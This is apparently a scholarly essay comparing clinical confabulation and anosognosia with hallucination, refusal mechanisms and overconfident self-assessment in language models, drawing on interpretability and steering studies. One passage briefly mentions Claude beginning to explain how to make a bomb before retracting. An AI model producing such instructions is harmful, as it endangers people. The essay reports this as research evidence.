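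The evidence from recovery is more direct. Schnider's group followed eight patients over five years. Those who stopped confabulating and regained their sense of the present also returned to normal scores on the second run, while those who still confabulated kept failing it. No other memory or executive test tracked recovery as well. Eight patients is a small sample, but a test score that changes with the symptom in the same person is better evidence than a difference in scores between two groups, which may differ in many other ways.

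The location of the damage is also consistent with this explanation. When patients with this form of confabulation had damage confined to one area, it was in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex or a region directly connected to it. Healthy people activate the same part of the cortex during repeated runs of the task.

A failed filter does not always produce confabulation. Nahum and colleagues mention rare patients who fail the tests, don't know where they are and behave as if they were not in hospital, but make no false claims because they hardly speak. Reality filtering is thus a theory of why some patients lose track of the present, and it explains confabulation only in those who talk about what they believe is happening.

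### Strategic retrieval

Moscovitch instead attributes confabulation to a failure in strategic retrieval. Some memories come to mind directly when something cues them, but in strategic retrieval a person has to search for a memory, then check whether it is the one he was looking for and whether it could be true. On Moscovitch's theory, a patient confabulates when a wrong memory comes up and the check fails to reject it. HW could see that four children in four months was odd, but he still did not reject the four months. Later versions of the theory add a "felt rightness", a sense that accompanies the decision to accept or reject a memory.

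Schnider and Moscovitch agree on much of what confabulations are made from. Moscovitch quotes the psychologist George Talland, who wrote in 1965 that they come mainly from the patient's actual experiences and past thoughts, modified and recombined by the mechanisms of normal remembering. They disagree about which check fails. Schnider thinks it is the check on whether a memory belongs to the present, while Moscovitch thinks it is the check on whether the memory is correct, and that confusion about the present is only one of the errors this failure can let through.

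In 2006 Asaf Gilboa, Moscovitch and their colleagues tested the theories against each other by comparing four patients who confabulated with eight who did not and with sixteen healthy people.

One study used Schnider's picture task and concluded that it was sensitive, meaning that it catches patients who confabulate, but not specific, because patients who don't confabulate can fail it too. The study therefore argued that confusing pictures from the task's two runs cannot be the whole cause of confabulation.

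They also tried a recognition task that included lookalikes, which were different drawings of a kind of object already shown in the same run. The confabulating patients mistook lookalikes for repetitions more often than the other patients did. To avoid this mistake, patients had to notice differences in detail rather than tell one run from another.

The remaining experiment is the hardest for Schnider's theory to explain. Gilboa and colleagues asked people to retell fairy tales and Bible stories, and the confabulating patients got more of the details wrong. Fairy tales aren't part of a patient's present or past, so a fault in a filter that only marks memories as "not now" should not affect how accurately the patient retells them. Such errors would be expected if the patient were failing to search memory and check the result.

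#### Replies from Geneva

Nahum and colleagues answer the point about specificity by suggesting that the picture task misclassifies patients when researchers ignore how severe each patient's amnesia is. In their own sample, a combination of the face task and delayed word recall identified all ten patients who acted on their confabulations and correctly ruled out 89% of the others. This is impressive, but the researchers chose the two measures and tested the combination on the same patients, which usually makes the accuracy look better than it is. Testing the combination on new patients would be fairer.

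They also suspect that false answers about general knowledge have a different cause from false answers about one's own life. In their questionnaire, 18 of 19 patients confabulated about their own lives or situations, but only 5 of 19 did so about general knowledge. Researchers who share Moscovitch's view could reply that recalling a single fact takes much less searching than recalling a whole fairy tale, so the questionnaire doesn't test general knowledge hard enough.

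Gilboa and colleagues had suggested that reality filtering is one component of strategic retrieval. Wahlen, Nahum and colleagues (2011), in *Fake or Fantasy*, tested this by combining both challenges in one task. Sixteen healthy people did two runs of drawings, with lookalikes in each. Lookalikes of drawings from the same run tested whether people could check details, and drawings familiar only from the first run tested whether they could tell the runs apart.

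Participants responded most slowly and least accurately to lookalikes within a run. Between 200 and 300 milliseconds, these lookalikes evoked a strong negative voltage at the front of the head. This voltage was particularly weak for drawings from the earlier run. A healthy brain therefore seems to use different processes to check whether a memory is accurate and whether it is current.

This is decent evidence against treating one process as part of the other, but it doesn't show which failure makes patients confabulate. It also complicates Schnider's own contrast between a fast filter and slow, deliberate monitoring, because the response to lookalikes appeared just as early.

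#### Which theory is ahead

Reality filtering is the better supported explanation for patients who are disoriented and act on their false beliefs. Two tests separate these patients from other amnesics, and the theory has a plausible location in the brain and matches the course of recovery, but most of this work is from one laboratory. Strategic retrieval covers more kinds of error, including the fairy tales, but the evidence from patients is sparser and its "check" is less precisely specified.

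Gilboa's experiment makes it difficult to argue that each theory explains a different group of patients. He and his colleagues selected their confabulating patients by their inappropriate acts, as Schnider does, and these same patients also distorted the stories. Perhaps one broad fault caused both problems, or perhaps an aneurysm in that region tends to damage two neighbouring processes at once, but four patients are too few to tell which.

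The Spanish review *Confabulations (II)* favors Moscovitch's account. It treats the gap-filling explanation as outdated and concludes that the latest version of strategic retrieval theory can incorporate the relevant parts of the other models. That may be right, but a theory that broad can also become hard to refute.

Gilboa has since made the account more specific. As Scientific American's *Is Your Brain Lying to You?* explains, he thinks many confabulating patients have trouble telling schemas apart. A schema is a set of associations about a familiar kind of situation, such as a visit to the doctor, and people use it to narrow the search for a memory of one particular visit. The retired psychiatrist who kept leaving her therapy sessions to see patients may have used the wrong schema, since a clinic fits both being a patient and being a psychiatrist. Schnider would say that her memories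 of working there were ordinary memories that weren't marked as out of date. Gilboa's explanation predicts that patients will also mix up situations that are both current or both long past, while Schnider's faulty filter predicts that they will mainly mistake the past for the present.

According to a related theory, source monitoring, confabulating patients can't tell where a memory came from, for instance whether they did something or only imagined it. This could explain why a patient remembers a meeting that he has only talked about. However, the psychologist Marcia Johnson and her colleagues compared one confabulating patient with patients who did not confabulate and found no difference on tests of source memory. A result from one patient can't refute the theory, but it does show that confabulation can occur without an unusually poor memory for sources.

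### Whether wishes shape the content

None of these theories explains why a patient confabulates one thing and not another. In *Confabulation: Constructing Motivated Memories*, Fotopoulou (2005) investigated whether patients' motives explain it. She studied 13 patients with severe confabulation, in three group experiments and two single-case studies, and compared them with healthy people and with frontal and amnesic patients who did not confabulate. In 2008 she and her colleagues reported that confabulations are biased towards pleasant content. This bias may well reflect a wish for a better life in patients who have lost their memory, job and independence.

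Some confabulations are hard to explain as wish fulfilment. One of the Geneva patients believed that he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, who were both alive and regularly visited him in hospital. Korsakoff recorded confabulations with dark content in the nineteenth century. Most of the beliefs that Schnider's patients act on concern meetings, shifts and family duties, and are neither pleasant nor dark.

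Schnider's laboratory reasoned that if wishes drive the confabulations that patients act on, pleasant material should affect the filter. *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (2016) describes a test of this idea in which 19 healthy people did the two-run picture task with photographs, half of them neutral and half pleasant. Pleasant photographs changed the brain's response, and people were slower and less accurate with them in both runs. But the electrical signature of reality filtering was about the same for both kinds of photograph.

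The result bears more on the filter than on Fotopoulou's proposal, which concerns which false memories patients produce. Emotion could influence which memories come to mind even if it has no effect on the filter. If a patient thinks more often about dinner parties than about hospital meals, a broken filter will let through more memories of dinner parties, even if it is equally likely to let through either kind. To test this, researchers would need to compare what comes to mind in patients whose filter has failed with what comes to mind in equally amnesic patients whose filter still works.

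## How a language model comes to answer what it does not know

Schnider and Moscovitch both argue that people confabulate when a check fails to stop a false memory. Language models contain a mechanism that looks a little like such a check. It affects whether a model answers a question or declines, and researchers have traced parts of it inside several models.

Their experiments work on the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers that the model computes for each token and updates layer by layer. Some directions in the space of possible hidden states correspond to things people can recognise, such as a positive tone. Researchers call such a direction a feature. One way to find features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state by adding together a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers can then push the hidden state along a feature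 and see how the output changes:

h_new = h + α d

Here h is the hidden state, d is the feature's direction and α is the strength of the push. This technique, called steering, can show that a feature affects the answer rather than merely accompanying it.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that separate names a model knows something about from names it doesn't. They tested two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

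Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, whatever the kind of name. One feature in the smaller model responded to both "Wilson Brown", a made-up player, and "Turquoise Submarine", a made-up Beatles song.

Ferrando and colleagues then asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined to answer almost every time. When they removed the feature's direction from the model's weights, it declined far less often than usual. The unaltered model declined a question about Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer when they strengthened the known-name feature. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The amounts added to strengthen the features were also about twice the size of the hidden state, so those tests are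 better evidence of what the features can do than of how much they affect answers in ordinary use.

The features came from the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline anything. Post-training therefore seems to have linked an existing ability to recognise names with a new tendency to decline. The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Certain parts of the model, called attention heads, retrieve facts about a name by drawing information from the tokens that spell it. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature, these heads drew less from the name, even when it was famous.

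### How Claude declines, and how it fails to

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces a fuller version of the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. Without the chat format, the model completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", which is a sensible guess because the name of a sport is very likely to come next. In the chat format, it apologises and replies that it can't find a sports figure of that name.

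Lindsey and colleagues explain the difference in four steps:

1. Any question in the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model starts out inclined to decline.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen that inclination.
3. If the name is familiar, like Michael Jordan's, "known entity" and "known answer" features become active and suppress the "can't answer" features.
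4. The features that favour naming a sport then prevail, and the model answers "Basketball".

Nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features for Batkin. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

The mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact requested. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model said it could not confidently name a paper, and the "known answer" features were inactive.

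The false answer about Karpathy is the only natural hallucination that Lindsey and colleagues trace in this way. They say that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are the successes. Activating the "unknown name" features was also not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, which counts against their account. Their explanation of the Karpathy answer is convincing, but it does not show how many of Claude's other false answers arise in the same way.

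### How close is this to a failed check on memory?

The Karpathy answer resembles the errors in the second run of Schnider's picture task, where patients mistake a familiar drawing for a repeated one. Claude's mechanism responds to a familiar name as if the requested fact were available, which it may not be. The timing is also similar, since Schnider's filter works before conscious recognition and Claude's features are active before the first word of the answer.

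But Moscovitch's check applies to a memory that a search has already returned. Claude's features respond to the name in the question, and none of the four steps checks the ImageNet paper as a candidate answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) places the fault later, at the point of output, where weakly supported text becomes an answer because nothing classifies its support as weak. This explanation fits the Karpathy case well, but it describes a missing component, and showing that a component is missing is harder than finding one.

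Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that comes closer to a check on the particular fact. In a small Gemma chat model, its activity just before the answer differed between right and wrong answers. In ordinary text, it responds to phrases about unknown causes and undisclosed details. Used alone to separate right answers from wrong ones, it scored 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. The test included only questions the model had tried to answer, so any uncertainty the feature registers had not prevented the wrong answers.

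Claude's default also differs from the one Schnider proposes for people. In Schnider's theory, memories feel current by default, so losing the filter leads to false claims. Claude declines to answer unless a familiar name suppresses its "can't answer" features, so losing the familiarity signal should cause needless refusals. Removing the unknown-name direction from Gemma resembles a patient's lesion more closely, because it made the model answer more questions it should have declined.

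To show more than a resemblance between confabulation and hallucination, researchers would need to find a mechanism in the model that checks candidate answers, disable it without damaging the model's stored facts, and find that the model then gives more false answers of the usual kinds. They would also need to show that failures of this mechanism account for a good share of false answers in ordinary use.

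If patients confabulate for the same reason Claude did, they should invent more about familiar subjects than unfamiliar ones. The question about Princess Lolita can't test this, because her name is both unfamiliar and one that nobody expects to know. A better test would ask for obscure facts about famous people, which nobody expects to know either. If patients still invented answers, the familiarity of the names would be the more likely cause.

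### Models that answer by default

Not every model starts out inclined to decline. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked small models 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Of the questions, 143 concerned well-known facts, 153 concerned obscure facts that the training text probably contained, and 488 were meant to concern events after the training text ended. The main model, Qwen3-1.7B, answered 30% of the questions correctly, declined to answer 19% and got 51% wrong.

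All 147 refusals were on questions about later events. Qwen never declined an obscure question, although it got two-thirds of them wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong actor when asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, which went to Rod Steiger. Kazei concludes that Qwen answers by default and that signs of a recent event, such as the year in the question, seem to trigger a refusal.

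Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude and declined 97.5% of the questions about later events that it did not get right. Kazei attributes the difference to post-training. Meta describes a stage that trains Llama 3 to decline questions it would otherwise get confidently wrong, while the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma mention nothing similar. That explanation is a reasonable guess, but the model families differ in other ways, and testing it would require changing the post-training within one family.

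#### Before the first word

Kazei also tested whether the hidden state before the first word predicts a refusal or a false answer. He trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the hidden state as its input. If Qwen refuses mostly when a question mentions 2025, the probe may only be detecting the year, so Kazei compared it with classifiers that used only the question's wording, subject and expected difficulty. The probe beat the best of them by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B, so in these two models the hidden state contains information about the coming refusal that the question alone does not provide. On Llama the gain was 2.2 points, which could be noise.

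Steering changed the opening of an answer more reliably than the rest. Kazei pushed the hidden state towards refusal on 30 later-event questions that Qwen had got wrong. With a push slightly smaller than the hidden state itself, 97% of the answers opened like a refusal (typically "As of…"), but only 30% were refusals. In the others, the model went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to begin with a refusal phrase, without changing its hidden state, also produced refusals about a third of the time. In Qwen, the steering direction therefore seems to control the opening words, while ordinary next-token prediction produces the rest. Gemma refused on 87% of the questions, but only under a push several times the size of its hidden state. With weaker pushes, it refused on 30 to 40%.

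Pushing Qwen in the opposite direction turned 77% of its refusals into wrong answers and left 93% of its correct answers correct, so the model had not been refusing questions it could answer correctly.

Kazei then searched a dictionary of 32,768 features for one that marks confabulation. One feature strongly promoted the refusal opening, but he found none that did the same for false answers. The features most associated with false answers tracked topic and phrasing. Kazei takes this to mean that a false answer is the model's ordinary attempt to answer when it lacks the fact. Talland similarly thought that patients' confabulations came from the mechanisms of normal remembering.

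However, the failure to find a confabulation feature is weak evidence. Kazei used one dictionary at one point in the model, and it captured only about half of the variation in the hidden states. If false answers occur because a check fails to activate, there might be no such feature to find.

An automated audit of 400 later-event questions flagged 22 as having wrong reference answers or false premises and 43 as ambiguous. Qwen also graded its own answers, but the probe's advantage remained when Kazei used grades from a different model with web search.

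### From small models to larger ones

Kazei's models have between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and results from models that small transfer poorly to frontier systems. Small models store fewer facts, so they have more occasions to guess. Kazei also switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, so he didn't test whether a model catches its own errors there. Llama and Qwen had different defaults despite being fairly close in size, so a small model's default can't be assumed to hold for a frontier system.

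Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used questions with no definitive answer, reading passages that did not contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed, along with answerable questions for comparison. Before the model wrote anything, they compared the scores it gave to possible first tokens:

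Δ = (highest score for a token that begins an answer) − (highest score for a token that begins a refusal)

If Δ is positive, the model is more likely to answer than to decline. On one unanswerable question, Δ was 3.25 for Qwen 3.5 4B. The scores are logarithmic, so the model assigned the best answering token about e^3.25, or 26, times the probability of the best declining token. The sign of Δ correctly predicted whether the models answered or declined 97.6% of the time.

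On average, Δ was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. A small set of components, typically about 5% of the total, had most of the influence. Those that promoted answering acted in earlier layers, while those that promoted declining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result. Making the answering components ten times stronger nearly eliminated refusals of answerable questions, but making the declining components even a thousand times stronger hardly reduced the number of unsupported answers.

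Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control and not of knowledge, because Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions were unanswerable. But this average difference doesn't show that a model had detected the problem in the particular questions it answered wrongly. A small classifier trained on the activity of the influential components provides better evidence. It was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models' own preferences at deciding when to answer, so the models had useful information that they weren't using. The improvement also appeared in models with 27 to 35 billion parameters, which are much larger than Kazei's. However, the result concerns questions that can't be answered from the available information, not facts that a model has failed to learn.

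*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a direction in a model's hidden state that perfectly separated invented names from real ones but made refusal words less likely. When the model was asked for the capital of the invented country Norlandia, its late layers overwhelmingly favoured repeating the start of the name. A model can therefore detect an unfamiliar name without being any more likely to decline, although Gemma's unknown-name feature did make refusal more likely.

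### Kopelman's types applied to a model

*The Character of Confabulation*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, borrows Kopelman's distinction between spontaneous and provoked confabulation. It classifies 200 outputs from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on trivia questions. The classification uses three measurements:

- the entropy of the model's token choices, as a sign of how confidently it delivers an answer;
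- the amount of elaboration, as a sign of storytelling;
- the gap between the confidence the model reports and its actual confidence, as a sign of failed self-monitoring.

False answers that are confident, elaborate and coherent count as spontaneous confabulations, and briefer ones count as provoked. These categories agreed fairly well with human labels on 50 examples (a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

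With reasoning on, the model attempted every question and confabulated on 66% of them (29% "spontaneous" and 37% "provoked"). With reasoning off, it declined to answer 69%. Accuracy was 17% with reasoning and 3% without. An accuracy score alone would show only the improvement, not the many additional false answers a user would have to deal with. Counting refusals and false answers separately is therefore useful, and it doesn't require clinical terms.

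The clinical terms fit badly. Every output was a reply to a trivia question, so all the false answers were provoked in the usual clinical sense, and "spontaneous" here means only confident and elaborate. The scheme also distinguishes the types by style, whereas patients in Geneva who acted on false beliefs did not necessarily give many false answers. A closer counterpart to spontaneous confabulation, which trivia questions can't produce, would be a model making a false claim nobody asked for and then acting on it, as when a software agent starts preparing for a meeting nobody has mentioned.

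Reasoning may also affect the measurement itself. A model that writes out its reasoning produces more text, and if any of that text counts as elaboration, some answers will look more "spontaneous" only because of the format.

### A formal equivalence?

*The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* makes the much bolder claim that the parallel with Korsakoff syndrome is formal, arguing that both systems commit to each step without checking it and that neither can detect the resulting errors. A language model, for instance, can't go back and change a token it has written.

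That is true of tokens, but the argument also requires that nothing checks an answer before the model commits to it. The familiar-name mechanism is a crude counterexample because it can stop an answer before the first word. A model can also retract what it has written. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, Claude began to explain how to make a bomb and then wrote that it could not provide detailed instructions.

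The medical side of the argument is weaker. The paper traces the disorder to the hippocampus, where damage prevents patients from storing new memories, but the typical Korsakoff damage and the orbitofrontal damage in Schnider's patients are both elsewhere. Even if the hippocampus were involved, a failure to store new memories would not be enough to cause the disorder, since severe amnesia alone doesn't make patients act on false beliefs. It also wouldn't explain why HW, who had a haemorrhage and not Korsakoff syndrome, was wrong about a marriage that began thirty years earlier.

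A formal equivalence would need a precise description of each system and a proof that their parts correspond and interact in the same way. The paper instead gives four general conditions, which it also applies to email and cloud file storage. These conditions are too broad to establish formal equivalence, since they would also make Korsakoff confabulation equivalent to a cloud service that deletes the wrong version of a file.

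### False answers written by a person

A more modest approach is to compare only the text. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, had one non-expert answer 212 questions from memory on subjects including medicine, finance and programming. For instance, the person might say that the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 corrects the folding of proteins, when it actually cuts DNA. Marín paired each false answer with a correct one of similar length. He also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write plausible false answers to the same questions.

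He then tested detectors based on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. A detector compared a correct and a false answer to a question, and succeeded if the correct answer's embedding was closer to the question's. Guessing would succeed half the time.

| Source of the false answers | Success rate across four embedding models |
|---|---|
| Non-expert, from memory | 69–78% |
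| Claude, told to write false answers | 73–76% |
| HaluEval, a standard benchmark written by ChatGPT | 88–97% |

Marín suggests that detectors do well on HaluEval because text carries traces of the instructions when a model is told to write something false. His own results count against this, because Claude was also told to write false answers, and they were about as hard to detect as the person's. The high scores may have more to do with HaluEval's particular questions and answers, since its false answers differ from the correct ones much more than Claude's or the person's do.

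Detection succeeded on 88% of the person's answers about how things work but only 57% of those in technical subjects with a standard form of explanation, such as programming. A false account of a database command can use the same vocabulary and structure as a correct one, whereas the CRISPR answer used words from a different part of biology.

Marín describes his method as provoked confabulation, but the non-expert was guessing on request and presumably knew it, whereas a confabulating patient believes the answer. Claude's false answers were also deliberate, because its instructions called for them, unlike the mistakes a model makes when asked for the truth. The similar detection rates therefore show that two quite different ways of producing false text can be equally hard to detect, but they are not evidence that patients and models share a mechanism.

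## Anosognosia and unawareness of one's own deficit

People with anosognosia are wrong about what they can do, whereas the errors of patients with memory disorders are mostly about their past or what they should be doing today. The nearest counterpart to anosognosia in a language model is a wrong estimate of its own abilities.

The best-studied form is anosognosia for hemiplegia, in which a person does not acknowledge paralysis of one side of the body, usually the left side after a stroke in the right hemisphere. *Restoring awareness* (Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou, 2014) reviews the interviews that clinicians use to detect it. The examiner might ask whether the patient has any weakness, and the patient says no. The examiner then says, "Please touch my hand with your left hand. Have you done it?" The arm doesn't move, but some patients say they have touched the hand. Others give an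 excuse, such as having just walked to the bathroom and being "too tired to show you now".

A patient who answers like this has failed to acknowledge the paralysis and invented a reason for not moving. In the terms applied to Henry's case, the denial is a primary confabulation and the excuse is a secondary one. Either fault can occur alone. Many patients simply say that the arm is fine. According to *Visuospatial Neglect*, only some people with anosognosia add invented excuses, which may come from a separate problem with executive functions. HW, who was not paralysed, invented a divorce to defend his four-month marriage. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* also describes patients who claim to have moved a paralysed arm without explicitly denying that it is paralysed.

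Many studies measure patients' awareness of their paralysis on a four-point scale. Patients score 0 if they mention the paralysis when asked a general question about their health, and 1 if they mention it only when asked about the strength of the limb. They score 2 if they admit it only after the examiner demonstrates it, and 3 if they do not admit it even then. According to Besharati and colleagues, in a study of 58 patients with right-hemisphere strokes, 38% had anosognosia after three days, 18% after a week and 5% after six months. Some of this recovery may not be real, because patients who hear the same questions repeatedly can learn the expected answer.

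### A failed comparison

When a healthy person decides to lift an arm, the brain sends a command to the muscles and uses a copy of that command to predict what the movement will feel like. It then compares the prediction with the sensations that come back. In *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Jenkinson and Fotopoulou explain that the feeling of having moved depends mainly on the prediction, and that sensation matters most when it contradicts the prediction. If the comparison fails, a patient who tries to lift a paralysed arm may feel that it went up.

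Researchers disagree about why some patients are unaware that an arm is paralyzed. Kenneth Heilman proposed that they never form the intention to move, so they predict no movement and notice no mismatch when the arm stays still. Chris Frith and his colleagues held that patients form the intention and predict the movement, but receive too little sensation from the limb. Anna Berti and her colleagues agreed that the intention is intact, but proposed that the damage is in the process that compares the predicted movement with the actual one.

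A 1994 study of one patient gives Heilman's proposal some support. When a healthy person squeezes with either hand, the chest muscles on both sides contract. This patient's chest muscles did not contract when he was asked to squeeze with the affected hand, as if he had not tried. But the clinical description suggests that he could squeeze a little with that hand, so he may not have been fully paralysed. Berti's group later asked another patient to reach with a paralysed arm and found muscle activity on that side of the upper back, so this patient was apparently trying to move.

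A 1997 experiment temporarily produced anosognosia in four patients. Before epilepsy surgery, doctors injected a barbiturate into an artery supplying one side of the brain, which left the patients briefly paralysed on one side and unaware of it. Three became more aware of the paralysis when they tried to move the arm. The fourth also needed to see that it had not moved. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou consider the evidence on intentions inconclusive, which is reasonable because so much of it comes from single patients. But Heilman's account doesn't explain why a patient who never intended to move would feel that she had.

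### Disconnected systems

A faulty comparison could explain why a patient doesn't notice that her arm stayed still, but not why she still believes she can move it after a doctor has told and shown her that she can't.

Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, looked for damage beyond the areas that control movement. They compared brain scans from 174 patients with right-hemisphere strokes, of whom 95 had anosognosia and 79 were paralysed but aware of it. They used each lesion's position to estimate which long-range connections it had cut, and adjusted for age, lesion size, memory, spatial neglect (inattention to one side) and other differences between the groups.

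Anosognosia was associated with damage to three systems:

- the premotor loop, which helps to plan and monitor movements;
- part of the limbic system, which Pacella and colleagues link to memory, emotion and beliefs about oneself;
- the ventral attention network, which helps a person notice that something matters.

Damage to all three systems together explained anosognosia better than damage to any one of them. Estimates of cut connections also predicted it much better than damage to the grey matter alone. The data were more than 150 times as probable under the model with the connections (a Bayes factor above 150). The best model included both kinds of damage.

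This was the largest lesion study of anosognosia for hemiplegia at the time, and its result fits patients who resist correction better than a purely motor account does. However, the study inferred which connections were cut from the lesions instead of measuring them. It also included only patients who scored 0, 2 or 3 on the awareness scale, so it provides little evidence about people who admit their paralysis when asked directly. *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Monai, Bernocchi and colleagues, 2020) mentions two studies that found damage to several long-range pathways, but both inferred this damage from lesions.

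### Motivated denial

The neurologist Joseph Babinski, who introduced the word "anosognosia" in 1914, suggested that patients might not know about their paralysis, or might deny it to protect themselves, as Gainotti (2026) recounts in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*.

Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn developed the idea of protective denial in the 1950s. According to *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia*, they asked relatives and close associates what the patients had been like before the stroke. Patients with anosognosia had used denial to cope with problems more often than patients who were aware of their paralysis. This is suggestive, but relatives who had just watched someone deny a paralysis may have remembered earlier denials more easily.

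Anosognosia can also be selective in ways that motivated denial doesn't easily explain. A patient may deny that an arm is paralysed but admit that a leg is, although both are bad news. Motivated denial also doesn't explain why right-hemisphere strokes cause the condition more often than left-hemisphere ones. Motives might still influence what patients say once they have lost awareness, much as they may influence which false memories other patients produce.

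### Evidence that some patients register the paralysis

Some patients deny that they are paralysed but stay in bed, while others admit it and then try to walk. These mismatches between words and actions led researchers to look for implicit awareness, knowledge that affects a person's actions but that the person cannot report.

In *Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (2010), Fotopoulou and her colleagues tested 14 paralysed stroke patients, seven of whom had anosognosia. The patients had to complete short sentences while holding back the ending that came to mind automatically. The sentences concerned disability, other unpleasant subjects, or neutral subjects. If a subject troubles someone, holding back the automatic ending should take longer. Sentences about disability slowed the patients with anosognosia more than they slowed the aware patients, even compared with other unpleasant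 sentences. Yet the patients with anosognosia rated the disability sentences as having nothing to do with them. Six of the seven showed this mismatch individually.

*Implicit Selective Attention* describes a related 2007 experiment in which words associated with paralysis distracted patients with anosognosia more than emotionally neutral words did.

Slow responses don't prove that a patient knows her arm is paralysed. Doctors and relatives have probably been talking to her about paralysis for days, and the subject could have become upsetting even if she thinks they are all mistaken. The comparison with other unpleasant sentences makes a general sensitivity to bad news unlikely, but it can't rule out distress about paralysis in particular. Besharati and colleagues also report a 2011 study that found implicit awareness in only five of 12 patients with anosognosia.

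#### Cold water and video

Cold water in the ear stimulates the vestibular system, which senses balance, and can make anosognosia disappear for a while. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* describes a patient, G. B., whose anosognosia score fell from 3 to 0 after this treatment and stayed there for two days. G. B. was an unusual case, ambidextrous with damage to the left hemisphere, but reports from the 1980s and 1990s describe temporary recovery in other patients. Berti proposes that the stimulation activates the insula and premotor cortex, which briefly restores what remains of the comparison between intended and actual movement. The recovery is hard to explain if patients deny their deficits to protect themselves, because cold water gives them no reason to stop.

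Video has had longer-lasting effects. In 2009, Fotopoulou and her colleagues had a patient with severe anosognosia watch a recording of themselves soon after a stroke, and the patient regained awareness and kept it. *Another perspective on anosognosia* reports a follow-up with two more patients who had severe anosognosia. *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer's Disease* says that these patients, who were 15 and 89 days past their strokes, both regained awareness after watching themselves.

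Three patients without a comparison group can't show how often video works. The early recoveries are especially hard to interpret because many patients recover in the first weeks anyway. The recovery 89 days after the stroke is better evidence, since unawareness that has lasted that long is less likely to end by coincidence on the day of a video. Besharati and colleagues also note that some patients judge their paralysis more accurately when they take another person's point of view. Video may help because it lets patients judge their arm as they would someone else's.

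These findings complicate the claim that the patient simply does not know. The sentence experiment suggests that some patients have information about the paralysis that affects their responses but not their explicit judgements. The recoveries after cold water and video show only that a patient can still understand and accept the fact under the right conditions. They do not show that the patient knew all along, because the water may have let G. B. detect the paralysis for the first time, and a video supplies new evidence. So when a patient with divided awareness denies her paralysis, her sincerity is less obvious than HW's.

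### Models' predictions of their own success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their percentage chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming problems before attempting any of them. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were somewhat better than chance at telling the problems they would solve from those they would fail. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

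In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested software agents, which are models that read files and edit code over many steps. Each agent attempted 100 difficult repairs to existing programs. A second agent built on the same model then inspected the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average predicted chance of success | Overestimate | Telling successes from failures (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
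|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 38 points | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 55 points | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 34 points | 0.55 |

In all three models, estimates made beforehand, from the task description and the existing code, separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made after seeing the finished work, though the differences could be chance. On one task, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it saw that the repair depended on a detail it couldn't look up. Another agent estimated 82% after reading a plausible but wrong repair.

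Telling the second agent to look for bugs helped. The share of failed repairs given an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. These figures come from models available in February 2026, and later models may perform differently.

#### Does failure correct the estimate?

Barkan and colleagues also gave models a series of nine programming contracts. A model could accept or decline each one, earning a dollar if its code worked and losing a dollar if it didn't. The researchers chose the problems so that a model had a 50% chance of solving each one. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while a model with perfect foresight would average 50 cents per contract. The model could see earlier contracts and their results, and the researchers told it to treat past failures as signs of overconfidence.

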